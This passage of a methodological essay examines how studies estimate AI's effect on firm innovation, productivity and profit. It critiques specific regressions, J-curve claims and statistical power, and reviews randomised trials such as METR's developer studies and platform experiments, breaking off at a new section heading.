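Some studies claim that AI helps up to a point and then does harm. Their regressions include AI intensity multiplied by itself, so AI moderates its own effect. Fan and Wang report such an inverted U in *The Inverted-U Relationship Between AI and Corporate Innovation Performance* (*Systems*, May 2026), which covers 2,847 Chinese manufacturers from 2010 to 2023, or 25,204 firm-years.

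The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of invention patent applications. The AI score is the logarithm of one plus the number of AI terms in the annual report. With firm and year effects, the coefficient is 0.153 on the score and −0.026 on its square. The curve peaks at a score of 2.948, or about 18 AI terms. Fan and Wang caution that this figure depends on context, but still advise firms beyond the peak to cut redundant AI investment.

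| AI terms in the report | AI score | Predicted outcome, compared with no AI terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 | 0.19 |
| 18 | 2.94 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 3.93 | 0.20 |
| 414 (the maximum) | 6.03 | −0.02 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Going from 18 terms to 50 lowers predicted patenting by only about 2.5 per cent.

Few firms lie beyond the peak. Fan and Wang do not report the share of firm-years there, but it cannot exceed about a fifth, given the mean score of 0.744 and standard deviation of 1.106. If the scores above zero followed a bell curve, it would be about 5 per cent. At least half of the firm-years have no AI terms. Because a parabola is symmetrical, the data on the left, where most firm-years lie, also influence how steeply it falls on the right. Gains that level off without turning negative can produce the same negative squared term.

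Fan and Wang support the inverted U by testing whether the curve slopes down at the highest score in the data. They report a slope 1.83 standard errors below zero. But the standard errors in their main regression imply that the slope is at most about 1.3 standard errors below zero, whatever the covariance between the two AI coefficients, and that would not be significant. When they add a cubic term, the curve still peaks at a score of about 3, but none of the three AI coefficients is significant.

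Even with fixed effects, the downturn may not come from firms passing the peak. *Interpreting Interactions in Linear Fixed-Effect Regression Models* shows that squared terms, like interactions, mix changes within firms with differences between them. The downturn may instead appear because firms that always mention AI a lot gain less from mentioning it more.

Fan and Wang attribute the downturn to a "homogenization trap", in which firms that rely on AI produce similar ideas. Their abstract cites an analysis of patent texts, but the method they describe compares AI word frequencies in annual reports. Reports that use many of the 73 AI terms on their list will share more of them, whether or not the firms' inventions are alike.

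The subgroup results are also hard to interpret. The peak comes at 2.212 for state-owned firms and 2.917 for non-state firms. Fan and Wang take this to mean that AI's benefits last longer outside the state sector. But the predicted gain at the peak is 1.52 for state-owned firms and only 0.20 for non-state firms, and it remains larger for state-owned firms up to about 73 AI terms. The full-sample coefficients are almost the same as those for non-state firms, so the state-owned curve may depend on few observations. The evidence is better for a difference between low-tech and high-tech industries, whose squared terms differ by 2.4 standard errors.

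### Industry concentration as the moderator

Fan and Wang also conclude that AI helps innovation more in competitive industries. They measure concentration as the sum of firms' squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly. The interaction with concentration is 0.736 for the AI score and −0.289 for its square, so one extra unit of concentration changes the slope of the AI curve by $0.736 - 0.578A$, where $A$ is the AI score. This change is positive for reports with at most two AI terms, which make up at least half of the sample. For these reports, the estimates imply that an extra AI term goes with a larger gain in concentrated industries, the opposite of the stated conclusion.

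The location of the peak depends on whether the regression uses concentration itself or its difference from the average. The paper's equation uses concentration itself, but adding the interactions barely changes the coefficient on the AI score (from 0.151 to 0.163), which suggests that Fan and Wang first subtracted the average concentration of 0.164. If so, the peak for an industry with a concentration of 0.10 is at a score of 6.1, higher than any score in the data, so the data would not show an inverted U in such industries. With unadjusted concentration, the peak would be at 2.1, or about seven AI terms.

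### Moderated mediation

Some studies combine the two tests and claim that a channel is stronger at certain firms, for example that AI improves performance through innovation mainly in high-tech industries. If the moderator can change both steps of the channel, the indirect effect is

$$\text{indirect effect at } W = (a_0 + a_1 W)(b_0 + b_1 W) \qquad (24)$$

Such a claim needs the assumptions of both tests. The mediator and performance must have no unmeasured common cause in any group, and the groups must be comparable in the ways described above.

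In the earlier example, the innovation channel did not exist, but differences in the quality of research heads created a false indirect effect of 0.18. If those differences existed only among high-tech firms, the estimated indirect effect would be 0.18 in high-tech industries and zero elsewhere. Researchers would conclude that the channel works only in high-tech firms, when it does not work in any firms.

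The moderator should also come before AI adoption, and the mediator after it. Separately from their moderator, Fan and Wang test a mediator, firms' ability to absorb new knowledge, which they measure by research spending and staff. Their performance equation uses the previous year's value of this measure, but AI use in 2020 cannot have raised research spending in 2019.

### Predicting where AI should have no effect

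Moderation tests are most useful when a theory predicts that AI will have no effect at certain firms. If AI raises returns only by speeding up customer support, it should do nothing for firms that provide no support. An estimated effect of 1.2 points at firms with large support departments and 0.9 at firms with none would suggest that most of the 1.2 points comes from other uses of AI or from a confounder.

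An estimate near zero at firms without support departments would support the theory and count against confounders common to both groups. If well-run firms both adopt more AI and earn more, that should raise the AI coefficient at those firms too. The prediction also doesn't depend on whether the effect is measured in money or logarithms, because an AI system that changes no firm's revenue has zero effect in both.

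The prediction is a real test only if researchers choose the groups before seeing the results and can measure AI use equally well in both. The estimate for the group expected to show no effect must also be precise. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.8 would be consistent with both no effect and the full effect of 1.2 points.

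## What a firm-level coefficient says about AI systems

Even if researchers removed every bias, so that $\beta$ in equation (1) was the true effect of a company's AI use on its profit margin, it would still describe the company rather than the AI system. A model's abilities affect a company's accounts only through several steps, each of which depends on things other than the model.

### From a capable model to reported profit

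First, staff have to use the AI. Yu and colleagues suggest several reasons they might not, including worries about who is accountable for mistakes, limited knowledge of AI, and tools that are too generic or awkward. A company can describe an AI system at length in its annual report even if few employees use the system.

Using the AI system then has to make the work faster or better. Staff may spend the time they save on a first draft checking the system's output.

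Faster work also has to relieve a bottleneck to raise a company's output. Suppose an insurer's assessors can handle 100 claims a day, but its payments team can process only 80. If AI lets the assessors handle 150, the insurer still settles 80. It gains only if it moves assessors to payments or employs fewer assessors, and firms may take time to make such changes.

Finally, the company has to keep the gain. Take a company with revenue of $100 million and profit of $10 million, whose AI does work that used to cost $2 million a year in wages.

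| What happens next | Change in profit margin (points) |
|---|---|
| The company keeps all its staff, who produce nothing extra in the time saved | 0 |
| It cuts its wage bill by $2 million and keeps the saving | 2.0 |
| It cuts its wage bill, but pays the AI supplier $1.5 million | 0.5 |
| It cuts its wage bill, but gives the remaining staff $1 million more | 1.0 |
| It cuts its wage bill, but competition forces it to lower prices by 2 per cent | 0.2 |

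The AI does the same work in every row. Profit can also rise when the AI does nothing useful. A new AI strategy may give managers a reason to close an unprofitable office that they could have closed anyway. Even an unbiased estimate of the effect of adopting AI would include the profit from that closure, because adoption led to the closure.

Competitors can often buy the same AI. Castellacci describes KPMG consultants who reported saving around ninety minutes a day with an assistant that KPMG's rivals can also buy, although they cannot buy the archive behind it. If every accounting firm achieved similar savings and passed them on to clients, the AI would be useful but none of the firms would be more profitable. Widespread adoption does not prove that the gains are large, either. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that firms may have to adopt even marginal efficiencies once their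 competitors do.

The coefficient can also overstate the benefit to the economy. If one of two retailers with equal sales uses AI to take $5 million of sales from the other, the gap between them becomes $10 million while their combined sales stay the same. The coefficient can understate the benefit when non-adopters share in it. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) examines how employees who change jobs spread AI knowledge between firms, which would raise the comparison group's productivity too.

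Comparing several outcomes can show which explanations for a coefficient are plausible. Outside the technology sector, Yu and colleagues estimate that deeply embedded AI goes with a profit margin 12.6 points higher, about 20 per cent more staff and no change in revenue per employee. If wages are 25 per cent of revenue, saving 12.6 points on wages alone would mean halving the wage bill relative to revenue, which at constant pay would require revenue per employee to double. The margin gain, if real, must therefore come mostly from something other than saved labour.

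### What "AI" includes in these scores

Castellacci's typology, from November 2026, classifies individual AI applications instead of firms. It asks four questions about each one.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How new is the application? | New only to the firm, or new to its market |
| Where does the AI come from? | Bought, or built in-house |
| What is it for? | Efficiency, winning and serving customers, or searching for innovations |
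| What kind of AI is it? | Analytical (predictions from structured data), perceptual (images, sound and sensors) or generative |

The answers combine into 36 types. The first two questions give four, which Castellacci illustrates with made-up examples. A law firm that subscribes to a standard contract-review tool is an adopter. "Co-invention" means putting bought AI to a new use, as when a salmon farm becomes the first to count sea lice with off-the-shelf computer vision. "Internalisation" means building what the firm could have bought, as when a hospital builds its own tool because patient records must not leave its computers. A shipping software firm that trains a new kind of model on vessel sensor data is an AI innovator.

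These applications affect a firm's accounts in different ways and at different times. A contract-review tool might cut costs within a year. An AI system that searches for new drugs might raise costs now and sales a decade later, so it could look like a failure in a regression on this year's return on assets even if it finds excellent drugs.

A single coefficient averages over all of them. In the simplest case, with one type of application per adopter,

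$$\beta = \sum_k s_k\,\beta_k \qquad (25)$$

where $s_k$ is the share of adopters with type $k$ and $\beta_k$ is that type's effect. Suppose 90 per cent of adopters have only a bought email assistant, which adds 0.1 points to their margins, and 10 per cent have rebuilt their main production process around AI, which adds 5 points. The average is 0.59 points, which describes neither group. In a sample with equal numbers of each, it would be 2.55. Two studies could therefore seem to disagree about whether AI works when each type of AI has the same effect in both.

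Castellacci suggests that such differences in composition may explain some of the disagreement between studies, but current data can hardly test this hypothesis. Of the 44 studies in Castellacci's review, 17 indicate whether the AI was bought or built, 13 indicate what kind it was, and none records whether the application was new to its market. Splitting firms into buyers and builders only partly solves the problem, because nearly 15 per cent of AI users in a French survey did both. A firm's mix can also change while its systems stay the same, because a co-invention becomes ordinary adoption once competitors copy it.

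"AI" covers much more than chatbots, so a score for "AI use" may reflect a large amount of older technology. Of the 1,140 applications in the US federal government's 2025 inventory that Castellacci could classify by purpose and technology, 47 per cent were analytical and 37 per cent generative. The count leaves out AI agents and applications labelled only as natural language processing, so it probably understates the role of language models. Government agencies may also use AI differently from firms.

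### Older systems in the data

Many panels contain little or no data from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

| Study | Sample years | Full years after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Cao, Hao and colleagues | 2003–2022 | 0 of 20 |
| Shi and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 0 of 13 |
| Jian and colleagues | 2011–2023 | 1 of 13 |
| Fan and Wang | 2010–2023 | 1 of 14 |
| Rice and Guerrini | 2010–2025 | 3 of 16 |
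| Yu and colleagues | 2016–2025 | 3 of 10 |

Adding a recent year to a long panel changes the average effect only slightly. Suppose AI had no effect until 2023 and then added 2 percentage points to users' margins. With the same number of users in every year from 2011 to 2023, the average effect would be 2/13, or about 0.15 percentage points. Researchers would need a separate estimate for 2023 to see the change.

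Models have since improved quickly, as the examination and mathematics results in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrate. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic, estimated that AI would add no more than about 0.55 per cent to total factor productivity over ten years. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, he acknowledged in October 2026 that agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks, had arrived faster than he had expected, but maintained that adoption in production remained slow.

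A panel that ends in 2022 cannot show whether AI systems released since then raise profits, whatever the sign of its coefficient. Even the newest panels lag, because companies whose financial year ends in December publish their 2026 accounts in 2027. Older data may still be informative about things that change more slowly than AI models, such as how long a factory takes to reorganise around a new technology.

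### Early losses and later gains

A study can also find no benefit because it measures performance too soon after adoption. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve" in 2021, in which companies first pay to redesign work and retrain staff, and benefit later. Part of the initial dip in productivity can come from the accounting rules described earlier for in-house spending, and the rest is real disruption.

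McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this pattern in US manufacturing. They had survey data on AI use at about 28,500 plants in 2021, and separate data on about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, whose growth they followed to 2021. Their AI index counts the technologies a business uses and, for the plants, the functions that rely on AI. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation higher index.

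| Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Between plants in 2021, with controls | Total factor productivity | −1.3% |
| The same, with an instrument for AI use | Total factor productivity | −44% |
| Within firms, 2012 to 2017 | Total factor productivity | −1.9% |
| Between firms by AI use in 2017, growth to 2021 | Employment | 0.8% |
| The same | Revenue | 0.5% |
| The same | Labour productivity | 0.3% |

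The instrumented estimates also show signs of disruption, with AI use increasing the stock of half-finished goods and the number of robots and reducing the number of workers. Losses are concentrated at plants at least 25 years old. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the loss at these plants to their abandoning established management practices, such as having production workers review performance figures.

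The 44 per cent loss is the least secure of these results. The instrument is whether a plant's manager did *not* name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants whose managers did not name this barrier score only 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use. By equation (16), if they were about 5 per cent less productive than the other plants for any reason other than AI use, that would produce the whole estimate. This could happen if the managers who name the barrier are the ones who have seriously considered AI and also run better plants, although the regression controls for several management practices.

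McElheran and colleagues checked the instrument at plants that make small custom orders and at single-plant firms, where it does not predict AI use and so should not predict productivity either. The productivity gaps there are only 1 to 2 per cent, but the standard errors are about 3 per cent, so the check cannot rule out a gap of 5 per cent. They interpret the 44 per cent estimate as applying to the roughly 3 per cent of plants whose adoption depended on having AI expertise. In an April 2025 version, they described their results as causal evidence, but in the December version they say the instrument is not meant to give definitive causal estimates.

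The evidence for the later gains is weaker still. At 0.3 per cent every four years, gains in labour productivity would take more than 20 years to make up for a 1.9 per cent loss, although the two figures use different productivity measures and growth could speed up. The gains are larger at young firms, but the paper's figure of about 2 per cent seems to apply to firms about a year old. The same regression implies about 0.8 per cent for ten-year-old firms.

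The growth figures also cover only firms that survived to 2021. If AI helped put the weakest adopters out of business, their exit would raise the average growth of the adopters that remain. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that selection probably makes the later gains look too large. They do not know when each firm adopted AI, so they cannot say when a typical firm starts to benefit. Their data on AI use predate generative AI, which may need less physical reorganisation than factory systems.

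### When a J-curve can explain any result

The J-curve becomes an excuse if every disappointing result counts as the bottom of the curve. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) says the return on AI investment is "there, but delayed", and notes that the lag for major technologies can last 20 to 30 years. If we allowed 30 years, nobody could judge an AI system installed in 2020 until 2050. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) similarly places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of the curve and argues that better specifications and checking will supply what is missing. That may be right, but the results would look just as weak now if the gains were never going to come.

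Some studies apply the J-curve label to quite different patterns. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) examines US banks around the first time each mentioned generative AI in its official filings. Adopters' return on assets was falling relative to comparison banks before that mention, then rose from about −0.10 to 0.30 percentage points in the quarter of the mention. The paper calls this a J-curve and attributes the decline to spending on preparation. But a technology that disrupts work should cause losses after people start using it, and few systems could transform a bank's profits within a quarter. Banks may instead be more willing to discuss AI when their results improve.

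In Yu and colleagues' J-curve, margins vary with the level of AI use, not with years since adoption, so a company could stay at the middle level, where margins are lowest, for a decade. The dip is no longer significant when they compare firms with others in the same sector and year.

To test for a J-curve, researchers need to decide before seeing the results when performance should recover. They can then estimate the effect separately for each year since adoption. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) demonstrates this on synthetic data with a known J-curve. The estimates are close to zero before adoption, −0.015 in the adoption year, 0.025 a year later and 0.061 after five years. The standard error rises from 0.003 in the adoption year to 0.013 after five years because only one group of adopters has been in the data for that long, and real studies will also estimate late gains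 less precisely for this reason.

Evidence against a J-curve would include early adopters being no better off by the chosen date, or a dip that began before anyone could have started preparing for AI. If reorganisation is supposed to cause the dip, a dip in firms that did not reorganise would also count against it. Researchers need to fix each firm's adoption date. Otherwise, a firm that replaces its AI every year could always be treated as starting a new curve, and a lack of gains would never count as evidence against one.

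### Could the study detect a useful AI system?

A null result is informative only if the study had a good chance of detecting a realistic effect. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time on tasks that make up 20 per cent of a firm's labour, and labour costs are 25 per cent of revenue. If the firm turns all the time saved into lower labour costs and keeps the money, its profit margin rises by

$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.005 \qquad (26)$$

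or 0.5 percentage points. Any fee for the AI would reduce this.

Now suppose researchers compare 500 adopters with 500 non-adopters, using one year before adoption and one year after. Each firm's margin also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 8 points and no connection between one year and the next. The standard error of the estimated effect is

$$SE = 8\sqrt{2\left(\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}\right)} \approx 0.72 \qquad (27)$$

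The 2 is there because each firm's change contains the noise of both years. For 80 per cent of estimates to pass the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. The smallest effect the study can detect with 80 per cent power is therefore $2.80 \times 0.72$, or about 2 points. The AI would have to save 40 per cent of the time on the same tasks, instead of 10 per cent, to have an effect that large.

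With a true effect of 0.5 points, the study would find a significant result only about 11 per cent of the time, so researchers should expect a null result even though the AI works as described. Significant estimates would exaggerate the effect, because an estimate must be at least 1.4 points from zero to be significant. Their average magnitude would be about 1.7 points, more than three times the true effect, and about one in 28 would have the wrong sign.

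Relaxing the assumption of independent noise lowers the smallest effect this study can detect, but not enough to detect the true effect. If a firm's noise had a correlation of 0.7 between the two years, more of it would cancel out in the comparison. The smallest detectable effect would then be about 1.1 points, still more than twice the true effect. With independent noise and five years of data on each side of adoption, it would be about 0.9 points.

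Readers can do the same calculation for published results using only the standard error. Yu and colleagues' estimate for deeply embedded AI outside the technology sector has a standard error of 4.2 points of margin, so their regression could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more. For revenue per employee, the standard error is 0.038 on a logarithmic scale, so the smallest gain they could reliably detect is about 11 per cent. An AI system that saved 2 per cent of a firm's labour, as in the example, would raise revenue per employee by only about 2 per cent.

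Detecting a difference of 0.5 points with 80 per cent power would take about 8,000 adopters and 8,000 non-adopters in the two-year design with independent noise. If 30 per cent of the supposed non-adopters were also using AI, the measured difference would shrink to 0.35 points and the study would need about twice as many firms.

Some of the Chinese panels are large enough to detect small effects. But a bigger sample reduces only the noise, and even a modest bias matters when the effect is this small. In the earlier example of firms that replaced old computer systems when they adopted AI, the bias was 0.6 points, which is more than the AI's whole benefit in the present example.

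## More direct tests: usage records, staged rollouts and experiments

There are more direct ways to test whether an AI system improves an outcome than a regression on company accounts. It is best to first record who uses which AI, then choose an outcome close to the work, find a fair comparison group, fix the analysis in advance, and finally trace the effect to the firm's sales and profit.

### Recording use and the model version

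A good usage record shows who used the AI, when, for what task and with which model. The model is easy to leave out, but it can matter a great deal. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A study that recorded only whether people used AI would have recorded the same AI use for both groups.

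### An outcome close to the work

Profit varies for so many reasons that a useful AI system may not visibly change it. The time it takes to answer a customer or fix a bug varies less, so an effect on it is easier to detect. But some outcomes close to the work, such as lines of code, are easy to inflate and can make AI look like a success even when it slows people down. In a METR trial, software developers who were allowed to use AI wrote 47 per cent more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the task, but took 19 per cent longer to finish (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

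Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the lottery, then measuring how long it took. AI could still change how thoroughly a developer did the task, so it helps to track quality too.

### Four ways to get a comparison group

| Design | Who is compared | Main assumption | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | People or tasks with and without AI, chosen by lottery | Few people get around the lottery or drop out because of it | Some people must work without AI |
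| Randomised encouragement | People who did and did not get training or advice, chosen by lottery | The encouragement affects the outcome only through AI use | Needs a much larger sample |
| Staged rollout | People who have the AI and people still waiting for it | Without AI, both groups would have changed alike | The comparison group disappears as the rollout finishes |
| Matched comparison | Adopters and similar non-adopters | No unmeasured difference explains why adopters' results changed | Adopters choose themselves |

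Encouragement is useful when a firm can't or won't withhold the AI. Suppose a firm invites a random half of its staff to AI training. Afterwards 60 per cent of the invited staff use AI, against 40 per cent of the others, and the invited staff complete 2 per cent more tasks. Dividing 2 per cent by the 0.2 difference in AI use, as in equation (15), gives a 10 per cent gain for the people who use AI because of the invitation. But the invitation changed the behaviour of only a fifth of the invited staff, so the study would have to include about 25 times as many people as one in which random assignment fully determines who uses AI.

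A workplace study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond relied mainly on a staged rollout, comparing customer-support agents who already had an AI assistant with agents still waiting for one. AI Native Landscape's summary of the study, *Generative AI at Work*, puts the productivity gain at 15 per cent on average and 34 per cent for novices. The summary calls the study a randomised trial, but the staged rollout, unlike random assignment, requires the assumption that the two groups' productivity would have followed parallel trends without the assistant.

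The data are from 2020 to 2022 and the assistant used a GPT-3-era model, so the 15 per cent figure is a poor guide to current systems. The explanation for it may be less dated. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, describes the earlier evidence as consistent with AI spreading the practices of more capable workers to less skilled ones.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

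A lottery doesn't prevent researchers from choosing among analyses after they see the results. In the 2025 METR trial, the raw average time was 34 per cent longer with AI allowed. The 19 per cent figure comes from a regression that adjusts for how long developers predicted, before the lottery, that each task would take, because the lottery happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks. The adjustment is sensible, but a researcher who wanted a larger effect could have reported 34 per cent.

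A plan written in advance should therefore specify the main outcome, the adjustments, the rules for excluding data, the study's end date and the smallest effect the study could detect.

### Perceived and measured gains among developers

In the METR trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI, and could check from screen recordings whether the developers followed these assignments. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

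The table converts the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers had spent many hours using the tools and still misjudged the direction of the effect. Their estimate differed from the measured result by 39 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the lower end is far above the 80 minutes they estimated.

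One likely cause is that these developers knew their code extremely well, so the AI could help them less. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the result to developers who work on small or unfamiliar projects. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21 per cent, with a wide confidence interval.

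The trial was also expensive for its precision. The developers' pay alone was roughly $74,000 ($150 an hour for about 490 hours), and the resulting confidence interval was 37 points wide.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour, probably contributed.

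The trial has data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate is a 4 per cent reduction, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. Neither result is statistically significant.

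Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI would cut the time by 60 per cent on half of them and by 4 per cent on the other half. The average saving would be 32 per cent. If the developer submits only the second half, the trial measures a saving of 4 per cent, even if the tasks are properly randomised.

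Some developers also left unfinished some of the tasks the lottery had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The lottery then no longer ensures that the completed tasks in the two groups are comparable. If developers abandon the longest tasks in the group without AI, the remaining ones take less time on average, and AI looks less useful than it is.

METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and both of these problems would make the estimates too low. Timing errors could bias them in either direction, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Counting the waiting time would make AI look slower, while leaving out time spent supervising the agent would make it look faster.

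The fixed-task pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoids the refusals because every participant gets an AI model. But it measures only how much better one model is than the other, on a task the researchers chose.

Surveys are much cheaper to run. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project barely needed one.

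Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. Two of them had public work available, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

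### Experiments outside software

Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. AI improved performance and helped less educated participants most. Everyone then did another exercise without AI, which is a way to check whether people had learned something or only delegated the work. Education still affected how well people did unassisted.

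Results from an online task provide little evidence about a firm's sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments that a large cross-border retail platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024, with samples ranging from tens of thousands to tens of millions of customers or products.

| Use of AI | What the control group had | Result |
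|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | No live help | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting searches | Standard search software | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Writing product descriptions | Existing descriptions | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Writing advertising titles | Existing titles | No detectable effect on sales |
| Disputing refund claims | Existing process | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live chats | Existing process | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

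The gains came mainly from more customers buying something, with little change in how much each buyer spent. Product returns and ratings did not get worse, so the extra sales do not seem to have come from misleading customers.

Differences in the control groups explain much of the variation. The chatbot's 16.3 per cent is the effect of AI help compared with no live help, so a shop that already employs people to answer questions should expect less. Managers also chose the uses they thought most promising, so the average effect of AI across all the platform's work is probably smaller. One of the five researchers worked for the platform as an employee and two as consultants.

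### Encouraging whole firms

Random assignment is harder among firms than among customers, but Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) did it with 515 high-growth startups in *Mapping AI into Production*. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, explains that every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

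The startups that studied the cases found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the control group and completed 12 per cent more tasks. They were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5 per cent lower, and their demand for labour did not change.

These figures measure the effect of the case studies, since both groups had AI. The extra revenue is all due to AI only if the case studies taught nothing else of value, but they also covered teams and business models. The control group's workshops reduce this concern, though they may not have been equally useful.

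The 1.9 figure is also a poor guide to how a typical startup did, because the revenue gains were largest in the top tenth. One participant went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. If 100 startups earned $1,000 each, adding two that earned $40,000 each would raise the average by about 80 per cent.

### From more code to more software

Researchers need to measure several stages of the same process to see whether faster work turns into more output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, did this for software, using records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records include the use of three AI coding tools, which firms adopted at different times. Chen and Stratton compared early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

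| After a firm adopts AI coding agents | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 30% |
| Code submissions for review | 23% |
| Finished software tasks | Small and not significant; at most 12% |
| Total employment | About zero; a fall of more than 2.9% ruled out |

Human review seems to have been the bottleneck, since reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The firm therefore got less extra software than extra code, as with the insurer whose payments team could not keep up with its assessors. The upper limit of 12 per cent still allows for a worthwhile gain.

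This comparison also assumes parallel trends. Chen and Stratton argue that much of the difference in timing comes from security checks, legal approval and pilots, which have little to do with a firm's growth. This is plausible, but a firm that is cutting costs might both postpone its purchase and slow its projects, which would make AI look better than it is.

### Small sellers on a Chinese platform

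*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, a November 2026 working paper by Barwick, Fang and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence linking AI use to firm growth. It studies a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. The platform introduced tools for product images, videos and titles in April 2024. In July it added tools for running the business, including daily performance reports, product suggestions and help with customer service. Sellers get a free month, then pay 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

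The platform's records show every request a seller made to the AI, which function the request used, and the seller's monthly operations and sales from October 2023 to July 2025. They therefore include AI use at tiny firms, which job postings and patents miss.

Barwick and colleagues matched adopters with similar non-adopters and compared how the two groups' results changed. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by an estimated 51.6 per cent and orders by 47.0 per cent, which implies that the average order value grew by only about 3 per cent. Adopters also reached more customers and updated their product lines faster, and the smallest sellers had the largest proportional gains.

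The paper proposes that AI helps sellers by making routine work cheaper and by improving information. As evidence of the first, adopters produced more product content, changed their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order, and the gains were largest for sellers whose costs had been highest relative to sales. As evidence of the second, adopters posted richer product details and gained most in markets where demand was hard to predict and buyers struggled to find the right product.

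These patterns are more informative than a standard mediation test because each mechanism implies which sellers should gain most. They don't rule out a confounder that was also strongest among those sellers.

The main weakness is that sellers chose whether to adopt. A seller about to launch a new product line has more reason to try a tool that writes listings, and its sales would grow even without the tool. Matching sellers on past results cannot control for such plans. But a confounder would have to be large to explain the whole estimate. If these launches doubled a seller's sales, they would have to be more than 50 percentage points more common among adopters than among their matches. A 10-point difference would explain less than a fifth of the estimate.

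Barwick and colleagues report that instrumental-variable estimates confirm the result. That is reassuring only if the instrument has no other route to sales.

The low price also raises doubt about whether the estimate applies to sellers that did not adopt the AI. A seller that keeps 10 per cent of each extra yuan of sales would recover the fee with monthly sales of only about 1,900 yuan, if its sales rose by 51.6 per cent. Yet enough similar sellers went without the AI to form a comparison group. They may not have known what it could do for them. They may also have had good reason to expect less from it than the adopters did, and in that case the estimate does not apply to them.

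The randomised experiments by Fang and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, also found much smaller effects. The gains from the chatbot, the search tool and the product descriptions compound to about 23 per cent, less than half of 51.6 per cent. The two sets of tools differ, so the figures need not match. Most of the experiments also compared groups of customers, so they measured extra spending on the platform as a whole. A single seller can gain more because it can also draw customers away from other sellers.

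Barwick and colleagues argue that AI expanded the market instead of only moving sales between sellers. In product categories where buyers and sellers had lacked good information, existing firms' sales rose, and more new firms and products entered. This is evidence of growth on the platform, though some of the additional sales could have come from other platforms or physical shops.

Nordqvist (2026), in *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers*, points out that profit may not rise in proportion to sales, since sellers also pay for advertising, delivery and returns. Ready-made tools that draw on a platform's own data may also help small sellers in ways that a standalone AI subscription would not.

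### What executives report

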